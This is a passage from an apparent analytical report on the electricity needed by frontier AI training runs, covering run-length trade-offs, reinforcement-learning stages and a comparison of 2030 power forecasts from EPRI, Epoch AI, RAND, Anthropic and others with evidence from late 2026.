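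It also shows how far off an outside estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit format, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN's post about the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to about 25,000 H100s. At 1.5 kW per chip, that lowers the power estimate from 75 MW to 38 MW. The original guess was careful and drew on prices and likely profit margins, but it was still probably too high by a factor of two.

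Some runs may have been larger. Nesov suspects that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and considers 3 × 10^26 in a 16-bit format for the first Fable 5 model. Over 100 days at 30% utilisation, that would require about 125 MW on GB200s or 175 MW on H100s. Even if this guess is right, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 would have needed about as much power as Grok 3 or slightly more, which is less than the several hundred megawatts that the trend implies.

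### Runs missing from the record

The trends cover only developers that disclose their hardware or whose hardware outsiders can work out. Epoch's frontier series has 15 models from 2020 and 2021 but only five from 2024 and 2025: two from Meta and one each from ByteDance, NVIDIA and xAI. The last OpenAI model in the series is GPT-4, and the last Google model is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both published in 2023. Three of today's most important developers have no models in the recent part of the series.

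It is unclear which way this biases the result. OpenAI or Google may have done runs larger than Grok 3 without disclosing them, in which case the true trend is steeper. But xAI publicised the size of its Memphis cluster, and companies with smaller clusters have less reason to do so, which would make the published points unusually high. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 weakened the assumption that developers that had disclosed nothing were matching or exceeding xAI, at least for Anthropic itself.

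In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for one unreleased model. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, but also when it improves its data or algorithms, so nobody can work out from a loss figure how many chips a training run used or how much power they drew.

Using release dates is also a problem, because models are released months after they are trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. At a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, typical training power rises by almost 60% in seven months. If the lag were the same for every model, the trend line would be shifted later but still have the right slope. If the lag has changed over time, growth looks faster than it was where the lag has shortened and slower where it has lengthened.

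Anthropic's loss figures give some idea of the current lag. Its chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that none had been released by early December. The August model's loss was 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The November model's loss was 0.225. Kaplan's statement about 10^26 FLOP covers only released models, so it sets no limit on the compute or power these three used.

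## Longer runs against higher peak power

A developer that cannot get enough power for a planned run can make the run longer. For a fixed amount of compute, doubling the duration halves the number of chips and the peak power, while energy use stays about the same. The table applies this to the 5 × 10^28 FLOP example, using Epoch AI's assumed price of about $3 million per GB200 rack.

| Run length | GPUs | Peak facility power | Energy at full draw | Cost of the racks |
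|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 7.3 million | 20 GW | 24 TWh | $300 billion |
| 100 days | 3.7 million | 10 GW | 24 TWh | $150 billion |
| 200 days | 1.8 million | 5 GW | 24 TWh | $75 billion |

Very short runs lose some efficiency. Each training step processes one batch of data, and above a "critical batch size" a larger batch improves the model very little. Epoch AI extrapolates that size to about 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which would then take about 1.8 million steps. Shortening the run from 100 days to 50 cuts the time for each step from 4.8 seconds to 2.4, and twice as many chips must split the same batch and combine their results in that time.

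Spreading a training job over more processors can cause only a modest loss of efficiency at smaller scales. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) expanded a job on the Aurora supercomputer from 384 to 12,288 processors and kept about 90% of the efficiency. The job ran about 29 times as fast on 32 times the hardware, so the same work took about 11% more processor time. It is unknown whether a job would scale as efficiently to millions of GPUs.

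### How long runs last

Training runs have grown longer, but published estimates of the growth rate differ. EPRI estimated growth of 26% a year for notable models since 2010 and about 50% a year for frontier models since 2018. Epoch AI has since estimated 40% a year for language models that were among the five largest when they appeared, based on 38 models released after 2020. It now estimates 20% a year for notable models since 2010.

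By 2025, frontier runs typically took 90 to 120 days. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models took 180 days. It trained Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

Most of the growth in the length of frontier training runs seems to have happened before GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 15 days for GPT-3, 64 for PaLM and 95 for GPT-4, but then 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for Grok 3. At 40% growth a year, run length would have risen from GPT-4's 95 days to about 180 by the time Grok 3 came out. Even EPRI's higher estimate for Grok 3 is only 120 days.

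Developers have said little about how long their 2026 training runs last. The latest model in Epoch AI's list is LG's EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, which trained for 133 days. In September 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). The announcement didn't include a start date, so the run's length can't be calculated from it.

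### The longest run worth doing

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts too early commits to worse ones. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into an upper limit on duration. They consider a developer with a fixed budget that must finish by a date T and can choose the start date S. If the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the run completes

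compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the starting value. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length is 1/g. On a longer run, waiting a day would gain more from better hardware than it would lose in training time. On a shorter run, starting a day earlier would be better.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues used 0.28, which gives 3.6 years. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, and adding a rate of 0.54 for them gives 14 to 15 months. Sevilla and colleagues took the 0.54 from a study of image recognition and suspected it was too low for language models.

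Newer estimates of yearly progress are higher. Epoch AI's 2025 update used a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, which lowered the limit to 8.6 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the algorithmic gain at sixfold. With the same hardware trend, g is ln 6 + ln 1.35, or 2.09, and the limit falls to about six months.

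| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from hardware | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.32× | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| 1.7× | 1.32× | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| 3× | 1.35× | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 1.35× | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| 50× | 1.35× | 4.21 | 2.8 months |

The last row is the top of the range that Ho and colleagues report. They measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. The results for the three families differ so much that the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. The limit on run length is therefore over three years at the bottom of that range and shorter than GPT-4's run at the top.

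A power shortage doesn't in itself justify training for longer than the limit. If power is fixed instead of money, g depends on FLOP per joule instead of FLOP per dollar. With a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency and the sixfold algorithmic gain, the best run length is still 5.6 months.

Extending a run all the way to the limit also adds little. At the sixfold rate, starting a run earlier so that it lasts 175 days instead of 100 yields only 14% more effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods). At the threefold rate, extending the run from 100 days to 8.6 months yields 41% more. This may partly explain why frontier runs have stayed near 100 days.

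The saving in power shrinks for the same reason. To finish on the same date as the 100-day run, the 200-day run in the first table has to start 100 days earlier and use older methods. At a sixfold yearly gain, methods that are 100 days older need 1.6 times as much compute for the same result. The 200-day run then needs about 8 GW instead of 5 GW, so it saves a fifth of the power instead of half and uses 63% more energy than the 100-day run. At a threefold gain, it needs about 7 GW. The developer can still use only 5 GW by starting when the 100-day run would have started and finishing 100 days later.

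### Adopting improvements midway

All these limits assume that a developer fixes its chips and methods on the first day, which is too strict for chips. Epoch AI believes developers can add newly bought chips during a run, with some engineering effort. Sevilla and colleagues also analysed this case, and in May 2026 they added a version that includes better algorithms. When budgets rise each year, their limit is 6.5 months with fixed hardware and 10.2 months if the developer can keep adding chips. With the newer estimates for hardware and algorithms, the same equations give 3.8 and 4.7 months.

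Adding chips during a run also weakens the link between duration and peak power. A run that starts at 5 GW and doubles to 10 GW halfway through takes 133 days to do what a steady 10 GW cluster does in 100, even though both peak at 10 GW.

Methods are harder to change partway through a run. A developer can install faster code or switch to better data, but a new model architecture usually means starting again. If developers could adopt every algorithmic improvement immediately and at no cost, while their chips stayed fixed, the best run length would be ln(1 + g_S/g_H) ÷ g_S, where g_S is the algorithmic rate and g_H is the hardware rate. This gives 13 months at the sixfold rate. Run length would still be limited because the early part of the run would have used poorer methods.

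OpenAI tried something close to this with OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it for 296 days, ending in 2019, and repeatedly changed its design without restarting. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version took two months and about a fifth of the compute to train, and it won nearly all its games against the original.

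Developers can apply some improvements after pretraining, so those improvements give no reason to delay it. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so a capability gap between models with equal loss shows how much improvement came after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also have nearly equal losses, and score 127, 142.5 and 149.

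The sixfold estimate covers capability progress from all sources, including RL, so it probably overstates how much a developer loses by pretraining with an old recipe. If half the gain (a factor of about 2.4 a year, since 2.4 × 2.4 ≈ 6) can come after pretraining, the limit on pretraining length rises from 5.7 months to 10. A limit of six to ten months seems more plausible than the original 14 to 15, but it is still two to three times the length of a typical frontier run.

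### Other costs and the value of the power saved

Competition probably shortens runs more than the theoretical limit does. EPRI notes that leading developers have released new models every couple of months, and that Meta and Google reportedly feel great urgency not to fall behind OpenAI. A developer that trains a model for 200 days also waits longer to learn from users and to discover flaws in its training recipe. Sevilla and colleagues write that errors and bugs can force a team to discard a half-finished run, which wastes more calendar time when the run is slow.

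A large run takes chips away from experiments, whatever its length. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimates that 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Spreading the same compute over twice the time would occupy half as many GPUs, or at least 100,000. This leaves more chips free for experiments at any moment, which favours long runs when total compute is fixed. The need for experiments favours short runs only if the developer would otherwise train for longer on a cluster of the same size, using more compute.

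Hardware failures work in a similar way. Meta could not train its OPT models on 128 servers for more than one or two days without a failure, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The expected number of failures depends on chip-days, which are the same whether a large cluster does the training quickly or a small one does it slowly. But each failure stops every chip, so it wastes twice as much chip time on a cluster twice the size. Vooturi and colleagues built fault tolerance into their training software to keep large jobs going.

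Developers with large fleets have another reason to prefer short runs. Sevilla and colleagues assume that a developer buys chips for one run, but the chips remain useful afterwards. They note that a developer renting a small part of a cloud company's capacity should wait as long as possible and then use many chips briefly. A company with several gigawatts of its own can do much the same by moving chips from other work, which gives the run high peak power without new construction.

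For a developer short of power, a longer run mainly delays the need for more. If the power of the largest runs grows 2.2 times a year, doubling the duration offsets about ten and a half months of growth. A second doubling would bring the run to 400 days, just short of the 2022 limit but well beyond the more plausible six to ten months. EPRI's forecast assumes that durations grow by only 10 to 20% a year, and at 15% they would reach 200 days by 2030.

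### When RL continues for months

A developer can continue RL for as long as it improves the model. xAI gave SpaceX and Tesla staff a private beta of Grok 4.5 while RL was still improving it, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Musk later wrote that Grok 4.8 would finish training and start RL, evidently using "training" to mean only pretraining. xAI had not yet released Grok 4.7 when he wrote this, so work on the two models overlapped. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as many rounds of generating and scoring text, and compares its rising resource needs with those of pretraining in early 2023.

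A run can therefore last three months or more than a year, depending on the definition. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have similar losses, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share one base model. If they do, OpenAI was still training that base almost a year after releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. Such a long run is consistent with the 1/g argument because OpenAI could adopt new methods for each stage.

Averaging over the later stages of training can make a power estimate much too low. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents each stage for a language model that took only 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Pretraining lasted about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, and training on long texts took another 20 hours. An intermediate stage then ran for 7 days on 64 GPUs, and post-training took around 10 days on 64 or fewer. Dividing the total of 250,000 GPU-hours by the combined 41 days gives an average of about 250 GPUs, about half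 the number the site had to power at peak.

At the frontier, RL could have a higher peak power than pretraining. If a developer splits the 5 × 10^28 FLOP equally between 100 days of pretraining at 30% utilisation and 200 days of RL at the illustrative 10% used earlier, pretraining needs 5 GW and RL needs 7.5 GW. Treating the two as one 300-day run gives an average of 6.7 GW, which is too little for the RL stage. The capacity the developer needs is therefore the highest result from applying the conversion formula to each stage separately.

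## Forecasts of the power needed by one training run in 2030

The most detailed public forecast of a single run's power is in the August 2025 white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI. It projects that the largest run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Other forecasts for 2030 give single figures between 6 and 10 GW. This narrow range is weak evidence of agreement because some figures are for a training run and others for a cluster or a site, and several come from the same small group of researchers.

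### Three growth rates

The white paper uses the growth formula introduced earlier, which divides the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency. EPRI gives a range for each rate:

- Training compute grows 4.2 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of frontier models by Sevilla and Roldán.
- Energy efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year. The higher figure includes a switch to 8-bit training.
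- Run length grows by 10 to 20% a year, compared with 26 to 50% in the past.

EPRI combines the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each rate and calculates the resulting growth in power. The median result is growth of 2.6 times a year, with a tenth of the results below 2.2 and a tenth above 2.9.

| | Slowest power growth | Middle | Fastest power growth |
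|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth per year | 3.6× | 4.2× | 4.9× |
| Efficiency growth per year | 1.52× | 1.42× | 1.33× |
| Run length growth per year | 1.20× | 1.15× | 1.10× |
| Power growth from these three values | 2.0× | 2.6× | 3.3× |
| Published result of the simulation | 2.2× | 2.6× | 2.9× |

The simulated range is narrower than the extremes because few draws put all three rates at the same end. It can be checked by hand. EPRI assumes log-normal distributions, so the logarithm of each growth rate follows a bell curve. If each range in the list covers 90% of the draws, the standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for run length. Independent spreads combine as

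√(0.094² + 0.041² + 0.026²) = 0.106

The 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations from the median, which puts them at 2.2 and 2.9, as published.

Compute growth accounts for about 80% of the variance. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, the range would hardly narrow.

The range of 2.2 to 2.9 does not mean there is an 80% chance that power growth will fall within it. The interval for compute reflects how precisely the past trend is known, not how likely it is to continue, and EPRI calls extending that trend to 2030 a simplification. EPRI also describes 33% and 52% as plausible scenarios for efficiency, not limits.

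### From growth rates to gigawatts

The white paper's main text starts the forecast from "around 100 MW in early 2025", but five years of growth from 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW, not the published 4 to 16 GW. The difference comes from rounding the baseline. In an appendix, EPRI puts its trend line at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, which reproduces the published figures.

| Power growth per year | Start of 2025 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2031 |
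|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 80 MW | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW | 9.1 GW |
| 2.6× | 80 MW | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW | 25 GW |
| 2.9× | 80 MW | 2.0 GW | 16 GW | 48 GW |

"By 2030" therefore means by the start of that year. At the same growth rates, the figures for the end of 2030 would be more than twice as high.

The 80 MW figure is a statistical estimate, not the power of a particular run. EPRI fitted a line to models released since 2012 that were among the five largest by training compute at release and whose power could be estimated. The line passes through the middle of that group, but the forecast is for the largest run, so EPRI raised the line by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter around it, to roughly the 80th percentile. Fitting only the record-setting runs would have been more direct, but there are too few of them for a reliable trend.

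EPRI uses 150 MW for Grok 3, which is almost twice the value on the adjusted line. Starting the forecast from 150 MW instead would give 8 to 31 GW in 2030. The published range covers only uncertainty about growth, so a different baseline could move both ends by nearly a factor of two.

### Extending the historic trend

EPRI also gives a simpler forecast, which extends the growth in the power used by the largest training runs since 2018. That power has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, and at this rate would reach about 4 GW at the start of 2030, the bottom of the published range. The forecast needs no separate assumptions about compute, chips or run length, only that whatever led developers to build bigger clusters will continue to do so at the same pace.

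The historic trend is lower mainly because training runs were getting longer during that period. With the middle values for compute and efficiency, the formula gives power growth of 2.3 times a year if run length grows by 26% a year, and 2.0 times if it grows by 50%. The observed rate of 2.2 falls between the two. If run length grows by only 15% while compute keeps its pace, clusters have to grow faster, and the rate rises to 2.6.

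Even 4 GW may be too high for a low estimate, based on a different dataset in which the power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year. EPRI also estimates power growth by dividing the annual growth in their computing performance (a factor of 2.5) by the annual growth in efficiency (1.33), which gives 1.88. Starting from 80 MW, these rates lead to only about 2 GW at the start of 2030. EPRI considers them roughly consistent with its historic trend, which is true over one year, but the difference compounds to a factor of about two over five years.

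### The authors' own objections

The simulation draws its three rates independently, although EPRI acknowledges that they affect each other. This problem is most serious at the high end, where run length grows by only 10% a year and developers make up the whole difference with larger clusters. EPRI says it is debatable whether developers would do this.

If growth in run length instead slows from 26% to 15% a year and developers expand their clusters no faster than before, compute growth falls from 4.2x to 3.8x a year and power growth doesn't change. Whether the forecast should be above the historic trend therefore depends on how developers respond to a limit on run length, and past data can't show this because the limit hasn't yet applied. EPRI argues for treating compute growth as fixed because it has stayed stable through many changes in the industry. Larger models also need more data and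 more preliminary experiments, which may keep compute growth near 4x a year even when chips improve suddenly.

The forecast also does not model power supply in detail. At the high end, one run would need more than 1% of the roughly 1,300 GW of US generating capacity. EPRI says that growth rates near the top of its range are less likely to be achievable, and that it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. It is more confident about gigawatt-scale runs by 2028, partly because companies had already announced sites of that size.

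### How other forecasts reach their figures

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, starts from a single model, Llama 3.1 405B. At 1,700 W for each of 16,000 H100s, its training run needed 27 MW, somewhat more than Epoch's later estimate of 22 MW. If the compute trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Three improvements offset part of that increase:

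4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit training) × 3 (longer runs) = 24

Power then rises by a factor of 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200, to roughly 6 GW. This assumes a run of 216 days, three times as long as Llama's 72-day run. If runs in 2030 lasted only 100 days, the same calculation would give about 12 GW.

Unlike the 2025 white paper, this study also estimates how much power a developer could obtain. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single US campus could draw 1 to 5 GW and a network of sites 2 to 45 GW, with a best guess of 8 GW for the network. The 6 GW run would therefore probably need more than one campus. A 5 GW campus could do the same computation, but training would take over 300 days.

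According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, forecast in early 2025 that training at one location would need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if growth in training compute continued. An eightfold rise in two years means growth by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the top of EPRI's range. At that rate, the 2025 figure would have been only about 45 MW, so RAND seems to combine a low starting point with fast growth.

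RAND's better-known figures, 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030, are for all AI data centers together (*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?*, 2025). The 2030 total is about 40 times the figure for one location.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, forecast the size of the leading cluster instead of the leading run. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, and project that the largest in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Their growth rate is the slowest of the group, with power doubling every 12 to 13 months, but they start from the 300 MW that xAI's Memphis cluster needed in March 2025, almost four times EPRI's baseline. Such a cluster could be split among many jobs, so 9 GW is a ceiling for a run on that campus.

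The highest near-term figures come from the AI developer Anthropic. In *Build AI in America* (2025), it anticipates using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It estimates that all frontier training in the US will need 20 to 25 GW by 2028, because a handful of companies will want similar capacity. Anthropic doesn't publish the compute or efficiency assumptions behind these figures, and it makes them conditional on the US removing obstacles to new energy projects, which the paper was written to argue for.

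In the newest forecast, from July 2026, Ostrovsky writes that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Most of the difference between this figure and the 4 GW from the historic trend comes from the later date, since growth of 2.2 times a year from 80 MW gives 9 GW when extended to the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Power | Date | What the figure covers | Main reason it differs |
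|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6 GW | 2030 | One run, at one or more sites | Runs become three times as long |
| RAND, quoted by TweakTown | up to 1 GW, then 8 GW | 2028, 2030 | Training at one location | Fast growth from a low start |
| Pilz and colleagues | 9 GW | June 2030 | One cluster on one campus | Starts from a 300 MW cluster |
| Anthropic | 2 GW, then 5 GW | 2027, 2028 | A data center used for one run | Assumes that energy projects speed up |
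| EPRI, main forecast | 1–2 GW, then 4–16 GW | start of 2028, start of 2030 | One run, at one or more sites | Growth in run length slows |
| EPRI, historic trend | about 4 GW | start of 2030 | One run, at one or more sites | Keeps past growth in power |
| Ostrovsky | 10 GW | end of the decade | One run, probably at several sites | Later date |

Much of the apparent disagreement between Anthropic and EPRI also comes from the dates they use. Anthropic's 5 GW in 2028 is at least 2.5 times EPRI's 1 to 2 GW. But if Anthropic meant the end of 2028, the comparable EPRI range is 1.9 to 5.7 GW, which includes 5 GW. Similarly, Anthropic's 2 GW in 2027 would be at the top of EPRI's range if it meant the end of that year.

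These forecasts support each other less than independent forecasts would. Epoch AI wrote the 2024 study, prepared EPRI's white paper and published Ostrovsky's article. Three of the four people who wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* were at Epoch, and the fourth, Pilz, was also the RAND report's lead author. Several of the forecasts extrapolate the same trend in training compute, so they will all be wrong if that trend does not continue.

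Unlike the other forecasters, Anthropic can draw on its own plans, but its forecast has already changed once. EPRI reports that in March 2025 Anthropic expected frontier runs to need 5 GW by 2027, spread over a network of clusters. Four months later, in *Build AI in America*, Anthropic forecast 2 GW for 2027 and 5 GW for 2028. In an undated statement, *Covering electricity price increases*, it says only that training one model will "soon require gigawatts of power".

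### The forecasts against the evidence of late 2026

Public estimates for individual runs are well below the forecast. At EPRI's growth rates, the largest run would have needed about 290 to 450 MW by August 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the highest estimate in Epoch AI's model database, which was still only "over one hundred megawatts" that month, about twenty times the power of GPT-3's run. This matches the 110 MW estimate for Grok 3, from February 2025, which suggests that no later model in the database had clearly exceeded it.

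The forecast could still be right, because Grok 4 may have used up to 300 MW and there are no power estimates for recent OpenAI or Google runs. But other evidence also suggests that runs have grown more slowly than expected. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest runs by compute, still lists Grok 4 first, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists GPT-5 at only about a fifth of Grok 3's compute. Anthropic also gives a figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models.

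Forecasts of cluster size have been more accurate. If power had doubled every 12 to 13 months from 300 MW in March 2025, the largest cluster would have needed about 870 to 950 MW by November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site then, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1,240 MW of facility power at Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon. The projection was somewhat low, although the gap is within the error of a satellite-based estimate. The projection also still fits construction plans, since a 13-month doubling time gives about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to reach 2.26 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW with cooling and losses.

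However, this is a generous test of a forecast about single systems, because a campus can hold several clusters. The same caution applies to RAND's forecast of up to 1 GW at one location by 2028. A site of that size existed more than a year early, but there is no public evidence that a single training run has used all of it.

The new sites also allow a rough check of EPRI's efficiency assumption. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These rates correspond to growth of 3.3 and 2.3 times a year, so computing capacity per watt has improved by about 43% a year, in the middle of the 33 to 52% range. However, both doubling times are rounded, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 26 to 63%.

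The same figures suggest that a shortage of hardware at single sites has not limited the largest runs. If the largest run had always used the same share of the largest site, and runs had become 10 to 20% longer each year, training compute would have grown 3.6 to 3.9 times a year, within EPRI's range of 3.6 to 4.9. If the largest runs have grown more slowly, developers have chosen to use a smaller share of their largest sites for each run, or to finish sooner.

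Total AI power has grown faster than expected. EPRI assumed a worldwide capacity of 10 GW for 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW for the last quarter of that year. A difference in method explains less than a fifth of this threefold gap. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' own power by 2.5 to include everything else at the site, while the white paper's figure of 1,500 W per H100 implies a multiplier of about 2.1.

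Other forecasts of the total were also too low. RAND estimated 10.7 GW at the start of 2025, a figure EPRI cites, and expected the industry to add 10 GW that year, for a total of about 21 GW by the end of 2025. A 2023 forecast quoted by Anthropic put the worldwide total at 14 to 19 GW in 2028, a level the industry passed about three years early.

Total power capacity and the power of the largest sites have so far kept up with or exceeded their forecasts, but the power used by the largest known training run has not. This counts against the common inference that the industry's rapid growth in power confirms the forecasts for single runs.

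EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW by 2028 is still physically possible. New Carlisle already has enough capacity for the lower end. For the upper end, Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2, a newer site of xAI's parent company, will have 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 2.1 GW in total at the default PUE of 1.4. A developer would have to devote nearly all of such a site to one run.

The next large forecast that can be checked is Anthropic's 2 GW training run in 2027. Running GB200s at 2 GW for 100 days, at 30% utilisation in an 8-bit format, would provide about 10^28 FLOP, at least 100 times the compute of most Claude models released in 2026. A ten-day run at the same power would still provide at least ten times the compute of those models.

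## Whether training compute will keep growing at the forecast rate

EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030 assumes that the compute used for the largest training run keeps growing about 4.2-fold a year. Most of the forecast's spread comes from uncertainty about that rate. The leading developers' total compute has been growing about as fast. Single runs may grow more slowly, because a developer can also use new chips to serve users, run experiments or train several models at once.

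### Returns from larger runs

More compute, power and data have consistently made AI systems better, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each doubling of compute tends to bring a similar gain but costs twice as much as the one before. These steady gains give developers a reason to train larger models but don't determine how quickly they will do so.

Anthropic's Mythos may have required an unusually large increase in training compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that it is about five times larger than earlier models, judging by its price, which is about five times higher. Training a model five times larger on the same data takes five times the compute. Price is weak evidence of size, though, since Anthropic can also charge more for a better model. Todd adds that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its training compute at such a rate.

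Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now delayed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a 16-bit format. That is five times Nesov's guess for the first Fable 5 model, which would match the 4.2-fold trend if the runs were 13 or 14 months apart. Nesov previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in an 8-bit format. Both estimates imply clusters of similar size because Rubin GPUs are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit. Either run would occupy 130,000 to 145,000 of these GPUs for 100 days at 30% utilisation and draw roughly 330 to 650 MW.

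Reinforcement learning (RL) gives developers another use for training compute. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

Expanding reinforcement learning (RL) from a small base adds little to a run's total compute at first. If RL takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by a factor of only 1.8, equal to about five months of growth at the forecast rate. xAI used its 200,000-chip cluster for RL on Grok 4, which took an estimated 1.4 times as much compute as Grok 3. A second tenfold increase would raise the total by a further factor of 5.5, so RL can sustain the trend only if it keeps improving models when it uses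 far more compute than pretraining.

### Developers' spending on compute

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3 times a year. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its spending because chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

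Spending is an imperfect guide to compute in 2026, because rental prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's agreement to pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium, for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI states its plans in gigawatts, which avoids this problem. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, power would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If chips also become 42% more efficient each year, the middle of EPRI's range, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

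Revenue has supported the growth in training compute so far. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was twelve times that of a year earlier, so its revenue grew faster than its compute spending. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue growth was slowing and that it had returned to an operating loss.

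Anthropic's commitments would not pay for fourfold annual growth until 2030. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of these commitments fall before the end of 2030. If annual compute spending started at $40 billion and quadrupled each year, it would use up the $448 billion by late 2028. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but they would have to be far larger to sustain that growth until 2030.

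Even if a developer's spending keeps quadrupling, its largest training run may not grow as fast. On the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 3 and only 3.3 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI's total compute grew by a larger factor than that in 2024 alone.

Anthropic's spending supports the same conclusion. It has grown about 90-fold since 2023, while most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If training runs had grown in step with spending, the corresponding 2023 models would have taken only about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. That seems too little for a company already competing with OpenAI, so most of the added compute probably went to uses other than larger training runs.

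Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's total compute has grown fourfold a year, roughly matching the growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the compute used for frontier training runs. It also notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, when the two growth rates seem to have diverged.

### Whether cheaper capability makes runs smaller

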